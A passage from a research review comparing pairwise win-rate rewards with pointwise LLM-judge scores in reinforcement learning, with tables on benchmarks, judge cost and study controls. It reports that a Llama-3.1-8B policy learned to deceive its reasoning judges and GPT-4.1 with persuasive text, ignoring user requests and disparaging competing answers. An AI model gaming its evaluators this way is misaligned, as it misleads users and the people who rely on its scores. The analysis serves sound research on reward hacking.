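Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but the best-scoring policy had learned to deceive both judges. In more than 100 examples that the researchers checked, its answers did not do what the user had asked but contained text that persuaded a judge to rate them highly. Rewriting the judge's instructions to target this behaviour did not help.

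Repeating the experiment with pairwise judges and round-robin win rates in groups of eight gave much the same result. The policy severely exploited a judge without reasoning, although that judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90% of test pairs. Training with a reasoning judge, which agreed on 94.8%, produced a policy that scored very well by deceiving judges.

That policy also did well on Arena-Hard 2.0, where GPT-4.1 is the judge:

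| Model | Creative writing | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on win rates | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on pointwise scores | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |

An eight-billion-parameter model had almost matched o3 without being nearly as good. The policy trained on win rates deceived GPT-4.1 more effectively than the one trained on pointwise scores, particularly on difficult prompts. Its judge was twice the size of the pointwise judge, so the type of reward may not be the cause. But the reward could plausibly have contributed, because Arena-Hard also compares answers in pairs, and this policy had learned, in part, to make the competing answer look worse. A policy trained on pointwise scores can't practise this because its training includes no competing answer.

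*Pref-GRPO*'s control shows only that turning scores into win rates slowed one kind of drift in an image generator. A language model can still learn to exploit a pairwise judge, as one did in these findings.

### The case for pointwise rewards

Some researchers keep to pointwise rewards mainly because pairwise judging takes more computation. The study of reasoning judges used pointwise rewards for most of its experiments, and ran no larger pairwise experiments, because training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long on the same hardware. Song and colleagues also cite the quadratic number of comparisons as a reason for training a pointwise judge.

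The penalty depends on the judge and the hardware. *Pref-GRPO* timed its rewards with the judge running in parallel on four separate GPUs:

| Images per group | Pointwise calls per step | Pointwise time | Pairwise calls per step | Pairwise time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 3 s | 112 | 7 s |
| 16 | 64 | 5 s | 480 | 22 s |

For groups of eight, the extra four seconds per step are easy to accept. But 112 calls for four groups of eight is only one call per pair, so these times don't include judging each pair in both orders.

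A fair comparison would also use the time that pointwise judging saves, as Song and colleagues did by having the pointwise judge grade each answer four times.

### How well do the studies isolate the comparison?

The next table lists what each study held fixed when it compared the two kinds of reward. The gain is the result with comparisons minus the result with pointwise scores. The gains come from different benchmarks, so their sizes are not comparable.

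| Study | Same judge? | Same number of judge calls? | Gain from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pref-GRPO*, control | Yes | Yes | +0.7 on UniGenBench |
| *Pref-GRPO*, full method | No | No | +5.8 on UniGenBench |
| *Voting with the Graph*, win rates, 14B model | Yes | No | +3.2 on Arena-Hard |
| *Reasoning Arena*, round robin | Yes | No | +2.2 on six benchmarks |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, every pair | Yes | No | +3.8 on AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected |
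| *Tournament-GRPO*, all pairs, second epoch | Yes | No | −0.1 against the best pointwise method |
| SERL against Self-Rewarding | No | No | +8.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected |

The two largest gains are in the two rows where the judge also changed. (SERL's judge starts as the same model but improves during training.) Of the four rows with the same judge but more calls, comparisons gained between 2 and 4 points in three rows and nothing in the fourth. *Tournament-GRPO* describes its all-pairs baseline as isolating the effect of direct comparison, but that baseline also uses more judge calls. The smallest positive gain is in the only row with equal calls, which is also the only row where the judge never saw two answers together.

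Most of these gains rest on a single training run per method. *Voting with the Graph* reports repeated runs, and they varied enough that a gain of 2 or 3 points between single runs could be partly luck. Even in that study, win rates did not always do better, since models trained on them scored lower than models trained on pointwise rewards on the first turn of MT-Bench.

Short training is another weakness, because exploitation can take time to appear. In the study of reasoning judges, the policies improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose sharply. SERL's average gain of about 10 points came within 48 steps. Such a short run can show that a method improves a model quickly, but it gives little evidence of what the policy would learn from the same judge with much longer training.

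Most of the policies have between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and many had a much larger judge, so it is unclear whether the results hold when the policy is as capable as its judge. Aggarwal and colleagues found that practice in judging helped a 32-billion-parameter judge train a small policy, but gave no benefit when the judge was as small as the policy.

Several studies use a different judge for the final test than for training, in case the policy has only learned to suit its training judge. Ou and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare summaries and stories. *GOPO* trained with a Skywork reward model and used GPT-5 to compare the results. *Pref-GRPO* used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 83% of 400 checks. Using a separate judge is better than using one for everything, but the Llama policy that learned to deceive one judge also deceived GPT-4.1,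 which had no part in its training.

Human readers are a stronger check, but few studies have asked them to compare a policy trained on comparisons with one trained on pointwise scores. *Writing-Zero* did, but the difference it found could easily be due to chance. *Tournament Style RL* also used human raters. Reading even a small sample of outputs can reveal problems that the score doesn't show, as it did for the policy that seemed to rival o3.
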